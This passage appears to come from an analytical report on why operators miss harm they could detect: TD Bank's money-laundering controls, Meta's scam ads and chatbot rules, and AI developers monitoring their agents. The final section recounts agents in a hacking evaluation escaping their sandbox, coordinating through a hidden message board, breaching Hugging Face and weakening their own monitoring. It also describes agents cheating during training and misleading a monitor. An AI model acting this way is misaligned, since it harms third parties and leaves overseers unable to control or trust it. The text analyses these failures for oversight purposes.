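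If closing the gap is expensive, an operator may honestly have decided that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. TD estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts from its new system. Failing to make a cheap repair is harder to excuse. In about 2011 the bank switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to test them and switch them back on, but left them off until late 2022. Restoring them would presumably have cost much less than almost tripling the staff. According to FinCEN, one of the rules would have produced just over 150 alerts about a single group of suspicious customers.

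An overseer can also check whether the gaps are in places where the operator profits from them. Honest mistakes should make some rules flag too much and others too little. TD admitted that the few changes it made to its rules almost always reduced the number of alerts, and that it intended this. For the opioid distributors, higher limits meant more sales. AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's main business, and less than a year later the DEA stopped that pharmacy from buying them. But doctors, many of them acting in good faith, were prescribing more opioids at the time, so a distributor only trying to keep up with legitimate demand would have raised its limits too.

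The best evidence may be what the operator does after discovering a gap. In July 2023 TD found that it had coded some international wire transfers as domestic, possibly for ten years, so its rules for high-risk countries had missed them. It planned a repair for October, as one would expect after an honest mistake. It responded differently when tests of the new system showed how many other transactions the old one was missing. FinCEN found that between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference but added no temporary controls and did not tell regulators. The bank began to act only after one of its regulators learned of the gap. Whatever the original reason for the omission, by then the bank was choosing to leave those transactions unmonitored.

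## Platforms and chatbots that earn from engagement

TD Bank missed launderers mainly because it wanted to save money on detection. A platform that sells advertising has a further reason to tolerate misses, because the fraudster is a paying customer. Meta is the best-documented case because reporters have described internal documents that its finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote between 2021 and 2025. Jeff Horwitz first described them in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (Reuters, November 2025). Two more investigations of them followed that December, and the Pulitzer Prizes later honoured the series.

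### What Meta expected to earn and to pay

Meta expected about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products. In a narrower estimate, staff calculated that Meta showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. The 15 billion presumably counts every time an advertisement was shown, so the number of different advertisements would be far smaller.

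In November 2024, Meta staff concluded that the company's income from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta was earning $3.5 billion from these advertisements every six months. Elsewhere, the staff anticipated fines of up to $1 billion.

This applies the earlier comparison between R, the revenue from an account, and L, the expected penalty for keeping a fraudster, to a whole class of advertisers. Even if Meta had to pay the full $1 billion in fines every year, it would lose only about a seventh of the revenue from these advertisers. An operator that considered only revenue and fines would remove nobody. Meta did ban advertisers, so it must have given some weight to other losses, such as users leaving. But according to the same November document, its leaders had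 decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

The limit on enforcement, 0.15 percent of revenue, probably allowed more removals than it seems to. When a platform removes an advertisement, the next-highest bidder takes the space, so the platform loses only the difference between the two bids. In the first half of 2025, the limit was about $135 million, or roughly 1.5 percent of what Meta would have earned from violating advertisements at the rate projected for 2024. Executives also planned a much bigger reduction in those advertisements' share of revenue, from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. The two figures may be compatible because replacement advertisements recover most of the lost revenue, and Meta's statement that the limit was not a hard one is plausible.

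Meta also tolerated more violations from bigger advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Some difference is defensible, because a large advertiser runs more ads and will collect more strikes by mistake. A limit on the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules would account for this without protecting the worst offenders.

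### How a higher price for suspects changes the payoff

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compete for space in an auction. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. In 2024, Meta began making advertisers pay more to win if they were probable fraudsters but scored below its 95 percent threshold. Staff called this policy "penalty bids".

This gives the operator a third choice besides keeping an account on normal terms and removing it. Take an account worth $1,000 in revenue, with an expected penalty of $2,000 if its owner is a fraudster. Without a surcharge, the operator removes accounts that are more than 50 percent likely to be fraudulent. Now suppose that a surcharge raises the price of each advertisement by 40 percent and the suspect buys 40 percent fewer. Revenue falls to 0.6 × 1.4 × $1,000, or $840, and the penalty falls with the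 number of advertisements to $1,200. For an account that is 60 percent likely to be fraudulent, the operator's results are:

| Choice | Revenue | Average penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep on normal terms | $1,000 | $1,200 | −$200 |
| Keep with surcharge | $840 | $720 | +$120 |
| Remove | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The surcharge makes it worthwhile for the operator to keep this account, which it would otherwise have removed. The operator's removal threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Accounts between 0.20 and 0.50, which it would have left alone, now also pay the surcharge and show fewer advertisements.

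The surcharge therefore reduces expected harm to the public in one range of scores and increases it in the other. If a fraudster does $9,000 of harm on normal terms, the expected harm from an account that scores 0.40 falls from $3,600 to $2,160. For an account that scores 0.60, it rises from zero to $3,240. Stone said that tests of penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Those tests are good evidence of the reduction, but they presumably kept the removal threshold fixed, in which case they could not detect the increase.

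An overseer could remove the second effect by making the operator pay the surcharge into a victims' fund. The operator in the example would then go back to removing accounts above 0.50. But it would have no reason to impose the surcharge on accounts below 0.50, so the overseer would have to require the surcharge there.

Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. Reuters tried to visit the company's stated headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

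### A crackdown in China

Outsiders can rarely tell how many more violations an operator could have caught, but Meta's treatment of its Chinese advertisers comes close to an experiment. China bans Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from those companies in 2024, and Horwitz and Tham reported that Meta attributed about 19 percent of it to scams and other banned advertisements. A special team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent.

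Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Some of the rebound might have happened anyway as fraudsters adapted. Still, Meta had halved the problem within months, so the technology cannot have been the main obstacle. In February 2025 managers decided to hold China's share of global harm steady instead of trying to bring Chinese advertisers into line with the rest of the world. Stone said this was part of focusing on the most serious risks to users worldwide.

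Meta also let some advertisements keep running after its software had flagged them. It sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, and it protected their advertisements from removal until a human had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating advertisements in a month, and more than three quarters of that spending came from protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million of the total. Meta says that these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

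Horwitz tested the protection with advertisements that promised a return of 10 percent a week. He told resellers that he intended to break Meta's rules, then bought the advertisements through them. In an early test without an agency, Meta's software had quickly shut down what it flagged, but the advertisements bought through resellers reached more than 20,000 people. Although the test was small, it suggests that the same classifier can stop a fraud or let it run depending on who sold the advertisement.

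### Meta's reply and what its figures measure

Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted view of its work. Stone said the rough estimate of 10.1 percent was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give an updated figure. He said staff had made the estimate to check Meta's planned spending on fighting fraud, and that Meta had gone ahead with that spending. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Meta, he said, doesn't want scams any more than its users and legitimate advertisers do.

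The fall in user reports is the best evidence in Meta's favour, but users may have stopped reporting scams because they learned that it achieves nothing. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* makes a similar objection. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. The staff hoped to cut this to 75 percent. Still, a 58 percent drop in reports seems too large for discouragement alone, unless something made users give up much faster than before.

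Removal counts are hard to interpret because they leave out the scams that got through. Platformer compares Meta's 134 million removals with the 415 million scam advertisements that Google removed in 2024, and takes Meta's lower count as a sign that it does worse. But Google may have received more scams. According to Platformer, no platform publishes how common the missed scams are.

A high detection percentage can mislead in the same way. Lazarus (2025) reports in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* that Meta proactively found more than 99 percent of the violating accounts associated with Chinese resellers. That percentage covers only accounts that Meta had found to be violating, so it leaves out any that nobody caught.

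Meta's rules also limited which scams counted as misses by its classifiers. Police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples of scams in 2024, and its staff decided that only 23 percent broke its policies. They wrote that the rest violated the spirit of the rules but not the letter. Those scams included offers of 80 percent off a designer brand and advertisements for fake concert tickets. Software that enforced Meta's policies perfectly would have missed about 112 of the 146 scams.

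Outside investigators can sometimes establish a minimum number of misses. Meta bans advertisements for "nudify" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people, and in June 2025 it announced new ways of detecting them. A letter to Zuckerberg from Senator Wyden's office (2026) cites the research group AI Forensics, which linked more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January 2026 to a network of 444 apps. Some of these apps hid their sexual features from anyone who had not arrived through an advertisement, so part of the failure may be technical. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many such advertisements Meta blocked.

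### Scams that regulators could not find

By 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent. To avoid the requirement, they began the clean-up mentioned earlier, deleting the scams that Japanese officials were likely to find in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements.

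Staff searched for the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams there. They described their aim as making problematic material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, they reported finding fewer than 100 scams in a week and none in its last four days. A ruling-party legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

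Meta then used the method elsewhere, with keywords for each country chosen to match what regulators might search for. It also made the Ad Library show only active ads by default, which hid ads it had already blocked. This was part of what staff called a "general global playbook" for delaying verification rules. Stone denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation and argued that staff check the library because fewer scams there mean fewer scams on the platform.

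He would be right if the searches were a random sample. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes 5 percent of the scams, but the regulators see a reduction of 100 percent.

In 2024 Taiwan's regulators told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry later reported that advertisements for investment scams had fallen by 96 percent and those for impersonation scams by 94 percent. Meta measured a smaller effect in its own tests, an immediate fall of up to 29 percent in scam advertisements where verification was compulsory. The ministry was counting particular kinds of scam over a longer period, and it had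 also built its own detection software and a public reporting site, so verification probably caused only part of the decline it reported.

Much of the improvement came from moving harm to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere, and staff noted that both the revenue and the harm moved with them. A fine in one country raises the expected penalty only there, so the operator can redirect fraud to countries where the penalty is still low.

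### Lawsuits and the European Commission's finding

In the United States, Section 230 shields platforms from much liability for what others post on them. Plaintiffs have tried to get around it by pointing to Meta's own part in the scams. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by investors who said that scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools. (When Horwitz placed his test advertisements, Meta's software offered ten alternative versions, one addressed to people "tired of living paycheck to paycheck".) The investors may have lost later, since Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* describes the dismissal of what appears to be the same case, on the ground that federal securities law barred the claims.

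Other plaintiffs rely on what Meta told the public. *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (The Star, 2026) explains that Santa Clara County in California, which sued in May 2026, treats Meta's assurances about fighting scams as part of the misconduct. Rhode Island followed on 22 October, the first state to do so. Its Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta helped design and target fraudulent advertisements while claiming to prevent them. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the state also wants Meta to surrender its gains, which would bring the penalty closer to the level at which keeping a fraudulent advertiser is never profitable.

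Meta calls the Rhode Island suit unfounded and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that, in a separate appeal brought by Facebook users, Meta argues its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Perfect detection is impossible, but Meta's critics mostly complain about fraud that it had already detected or could have detected by spending more.

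The largest threat may come from Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, had failed to adapt its detection of the fake accounts behind them, and had given users poor tools for reporting them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still reply. It firmly rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

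If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide turnover. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the maximum would be about $9.9 billion, more than Meta earned in a year from higher-risk scam advertisements and almost ten times the largest fine its staff had anticipated. The staff's estimate may have been too low for American courts as well. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a data privacy case. That case did not concern scam advertisements, but like Rhode Island's, it accused Meta of deceiving consumers.

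### Chatbots that must notice children and people in crisis

A chatbot's operator has more control over harmful conversations than a platform has over advertisements, because the operator's software writes half of each conversation. The operator also decides what counts as a violation. In August 2025 Horwitz described a Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. The document permitted the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. A classifier built to enforce them could have measured 100 percent recall and still let all such conversations through.

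Meta deleted these passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them erroneous and said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but he acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had earlier scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that.

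Adults can be vulnerable too. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and was increasingly confused, came to believe that a Meta chatbot was a young woman. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later. Meta's rules did not bar chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet. A detector that recognised his confusion would have been little use unless Meta had also decided that the chatbot should then stop.

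The stakes are similar when a chatbot estimates users' ages and gives probable minors a restricted version. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 100,000 of them are minors. With a high threshold, the classifier restricts 60,000 minors and 9,000 adults, and with a low one it restricts 90,000 of each. The lower threshold therefore protects 30,000 more minors and inconveniences 81,000 more adults. If the adults can prove their age in a couple of minutes, each mistake does them little harm, and the best threshold for society should be far lower than the one for closing a business's account. But an operator that earns from engagement may lose some use from all 111,000 of these additional people, including the 30,000 minors it restricted correctly.

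The best threshold for detecting users at risk of harming themselves depends on what the chatbot does after a flag. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves such a user, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it flags 900 people at risk and 9,990 who are not, so about 8 percent of its flags are correct. That would be far too low if every flag led to a call to the police, but acceptable if the chatbot only mentioned a helpline. An operator that uses one threshold for every response has to set it high enough for the most drastic one, and so misses people whom a gentler response could have helped.

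These misses are also hard to discover. A fraud victim usually notices the missing money, but someone in crisis may never tell the operator that the chatbot failed to respond properly. Sometimes the operator hears from the family instead. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots caused his suicide. The company declined to comment on the suit but said it tells users that its characters are not real people and has safeguards for children. An operator that learned of misses only from lawsuits would have far too few examples to estimate its classifier's recall.

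### When advertisers discipline a platform

Honest advertisers could in principle pressure a platform to moderate, even though victims can't. Madio and Quinn (2020), in *User-Generated Content, Strategic Moderation, and Advertising*, model a platform that is free to users and charges advertisers. Some posts are unsafe, meaning that some users enjoy them but advertisers do not want to appear beside them. Stricter moderation makes advertisers willing to pay more for each user they reach, but it also drives some users away.

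In the model, if moderation is cheap, the platform always does more of it as advertisers worry more about their reputations. If it is expensive, the platform at first does more but eventually gives up, because satisfying advertisers would cost too much and lose too many users. When users can switch easily between two competing platforms, each moderates less to attract them. A tax on every advertisement also reduces moderation, because the platform then gains less from pleasing advertisers.

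Madio and Quinn mention real cases of both effects. YouTube removed hundreds of channels after large companies suspended their advertising between 2017 and 2019. Tumblr, a blogging site, lost nearly 30 percent of its traffic after it banned pornography in 2018. Madio and Quinn conclude that advertiser boycotts are unlikely to succeed when enough users want the material.

Few users want to be defrauded, so a platform that removes scams does not face the Tumblr problem. But a scam advertiser pays the platform directly, which the model does not include, and bids against honest businesses for the same space, which usually raises prices. Santa Clara County's complaint alleges that scams squeeze small businesses out of fair access to customers, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a press release from the county's outside lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz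 Berger & Grossmann. Those businesses might want Meta to remove the scams, but Meta loses almost nothing when one small business stops advertising.

Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that scams make advertising less effective for everyone if people stop trusting it. That gives a platform a reason to act, though the loss of trust may take years to affect revenue. Large advertisers can apply pressure sooner when a scam uses their name. In 2022 Meta classified scam advertisements in general as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on those impersonating celebrities and major brands, partly because they risked upsetting advertisers. A fraudulent investment fund that impersonated nobody would not have threatened any advertiser's reputation, however much its victims lost. A harmful chatbot conversation is even less likely to worry advertisers,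 because it is private and usually no brand appears beside it.

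## AI developers monitoring their own agents

An AI developer can gain indirectly from missing its own agent's misbehaviour in a test, because an alert may stop an experiment or delay a release. The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff and security tools detected several warning signs in the weeks before it, but the company did not stop its agents in time.

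### How monitoring works and what an alert costs

An agent usually writes its reasoning in ordinary language, which researchers call its chain of thought, then takes an action such as running a program and reasons about the result. A developer can have a second model read the reasoning and actions and flag the agent when it seems to be exceeding its task. Some monitors check an action before it happens and can block it. Others check it afterwards, so they cannot prevent the first harmful action but may prevent later ones. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, explains that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

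Having a large model read everything would be expensive, so OpenAI now monitors its agents in stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors first examine the agent's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful models, which examine the agent's reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. The most serious cases go to staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored agents.

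Responding to an alert can take little time and effort or a great deal. In the easiest case, a monitor pauses an employee's agent and the employee checks what it was doing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system like this, which the company built after new kinds of failure led it to pause internal access to a long-running model. An employee who decides that the alert was false can quickly let the agent continue, but that employee is also the person who wants the work finished.

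At worst, a developer may have to stop training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI went two weeks without running reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paused its riskier training for several weeks after discovering breaches by its own agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After a confirmed breach, a developer also has duties to outsiders, such as warning the affected companies, helping them replace stolen credentials and, under some laws, reporting to a regulator.

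### Six weeks of warning signs

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can break into software by exploiting its flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, but could fetch software from a service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the classifiers that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking, in order to measure the models' full capabilities.

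The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some agents had already learned during training in May to leave each other messages on the internal software service and to use it to reach the internet.

An internal team saw an agent doing both in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

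By late on 4 July, the agents had overloaded the software service and it had failed. After another alert the next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline that day, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of this response were unaware of the message board and its significance. But one team had seen agents using the board in May, and on-call staff had identified it in June.

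The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, conducted a short outside investigation, with OpenAI setting its scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and some 700 of them joined the attack.

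OpenAI had monitors that could have read these agents' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It had concentrated them on the coding agents its employees use and on many of its main training runs, which it considered riskier.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials, because agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that its attacker had taken the same credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

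OpenAI discovered the breach nine days after it began, and only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face might soon have connected the breach to OpenAI on its own, because its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

Most of what we know about the warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at activity from 7 July onwards and did not examine how the company responded or investigated.

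### What better monitoring would have changed

OpenAI tested its newer safeguards on records of the incident and found that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had adjusted its monitors for its retrospective reviews to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. If the deployed system benefited from those adjustments, the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on a different incident. OpenAI's published reports also don't show that anyone outside the company has confirmed the finding.

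The 27 June alert also came two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the page in OpenAI's reconstruction would have come, but an earlier warning helps only if the people who receive it stop the agents.

OpenAI's new rule addresses this by expecting staff to pause the activity for the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, responders seem to have needed a good reason to stop a run.

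Suppose that pausing an evaluation costs $50,000, whether or not the alert is correct, and that a breach would do $5 million of harm. Pausing is then worthwhile for society whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 percent. But if the developer expects to bear only $200,000 of the harm, pausing is worthwhile for the developer only when the chance is above 25 percent. A rule that staff must pause unless they can rule out a violation makes them stop at much lower probabilities than that, which brings the developer's threshold closer to society's.

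The rule also makes each top-priority alert more burdensome for OpenAI, which gives the company a reason to put fewer alerts in that category. OpenAI decides which alerts are severe enough to trigger the rule, and its own staff decide whether an alert is false. TD Bank's managers faced a similar temptation to limit alerts, and they approved changes to the bank's rules only if the changes would not produce more of them.

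The process may also be too slow to stop a single fast action. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. On 11 July, agents obtained their first internal data from Hugging Face about three minutes after starting the final step. A response within an hour would still have been soon enough to interrupt the campaign, which lasted days. OpenAI says it is working on tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page quickly.

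Leaving the production classifiers on would not have been a good way to monitor the agents. OpenAI found that the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. Staff would have received alerts about work OpenAI had assigned and learned to ignore them. A useful monitor has to distinguish the systems an agent may attack from those it may not. OpenAI's "auto-review" system, which uses another model to check actions that need special permission, seems closer to doing this. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record examined.

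OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, use tools. For its more powerful Astra models, it requires them for every use with tools. The monitors may still become less effective. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's written reasoning was substantially less revealing of possible misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine coding had weakened its internal monitoring.

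### What the old logs contained

Developers keep records of what their agents do, so they can search for false negatives long afterwards. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from past training and evaluation runs. It found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. In some cases the training had rewarded this behaviour. The evidence was therefore in OpenAI's logs before the ExploitGym evaluation began.

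CTech, citing Reuters' sources, reported that the wider search found other cases of agents escaping containment. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI said in September it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The company was prioritizing the cases that had harmed third parties most, and was still examining milder abuse such as spam.

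Outsiders found some of that milder abuse first. Independent researchers discovered that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, which served as their message board for about two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) then described traces that researchers had found on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Because these sites were public, outsiders could look for OpenAI's misses without its logs. They could not have done this for misbehaviour that stayed inside the company's network.

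After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 hacking evaluations and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A partner had built these tests, and a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet even though the models were told they had no access.

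The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the search had left out a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff noticed those records in August while gathering material for METR's planned investigation of the incidents. This was a failure of coverage, as when TD Bank's software never checked some transactions. A better classifier applied to the same 141,000 records would not have found the incident.

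Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. People could not have done this review, which would have taken more than 75 years of full-time work even at one minute per record, though a single run in the known incidents lasted at least ten hours. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

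The search found the known cases, but this is only partly reassuring because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Anthropic also ran several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. A new system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried the company most, because the agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they relied on what the models had written and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

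### METR's report on four companies

METR examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before any of these incidents became public, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored agents.

METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it robust against a determined effort to find it or shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

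METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. The best models of the time needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The Hugging Face agents also wrote down what they were doing, often quite openly, but OpenAI had no monitor reading it.

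The report gave the four companies little reason to compete on detection. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them, so a company with good monitors gained no visible advantage over one with poor ones. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR says it accepted such terms partly to maintain good working relationships, and that it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged developers to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers.

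### Incentives and the rival explanations

OpenAI had a sound reason to switch off its production classifiers. If they had blocked the agents' attempts at hacking, the test would have measured the classifiers instead of the models. But this doesn't explain why no monitor read the agents' reasoning. A monitor that only alerts staff leaves the result unchanged unless someone stops the run. Anthropic was already monitoring some high-risk evaluations in real time, so such monitoring was possible. Caution is easier to justify in training, where a model penalised for what a monitor flags might learn to hide it. That concern hardly applies to an evaluation, because an evaluation doesn't change the model.

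Alert overload explains some of Anthropic's difficulties. In the spring of 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that rewarded cheating, but a person had to judge each flag, and flags began to arrive faster than staff could review them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives. Anthropic eventually froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of them.

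Overload is a much weaker explanation for OpenAI's case. The reasoning monitors were not running, so they produced no alerts about these evaluations. Staff investigated the 27 June alert and understood much of what was happening. Overload is also partly a company's own choice, because the company decides how many reviewers to employ.

The strongest evidence that inexperience explains the missing monitoring is that OpenAI was a victim. Agents took control of its servers and obtained its credentials, which no company would tolerate to save the cost of a monitor. OpenAI had trusted its sandbox to contain the agents, and it calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Anthropic made much the same mistake. It admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it generally reviewed only a sample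 of them afterwards. Two companies could easily make the same mistake because the problem was new. But they also had similar incentives, since both were competing to release better models and neither had customers who would notice a missing monitor on an internal test.

Inexperience explains less convincingly what OpenAI did after the alerts. On 27 June its staff knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI had acted within a day when the agents broke a service its researchers needed, but not when they were only behaving strangely. This would fit a company that gave more weight to interruptions to its research than to possible harm to outsiders. But the evidence of a serious compromise was also much stronger on 5 July, so a careful company with no conflict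 of interest might have responded differently to the two alerts too.

The speed of the later changes shows that technology was not the main obstacle. According to AiNews, OpenAI already had a monitor that had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. Within a month of disclosing the breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to the kinds of evaluation it had left out. Technology was not the main obstacle to searching logs either. Anthropic had records of its January incident for about seven months but started searching them only after a competitor's agents made the news. Still, a company that has just learned that a danger is real will spend more on preventing it, whatever penalties it faces.

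Both developers also did things that would be surprising if they only wanted to avoid bad news. OpenAI paused its own training at considerable cost. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched thousands of times as many records for more, and published both the incident and the search's result. Outside scrutiny may have helped, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing records for METR, which might have found it if Anthropic had not.

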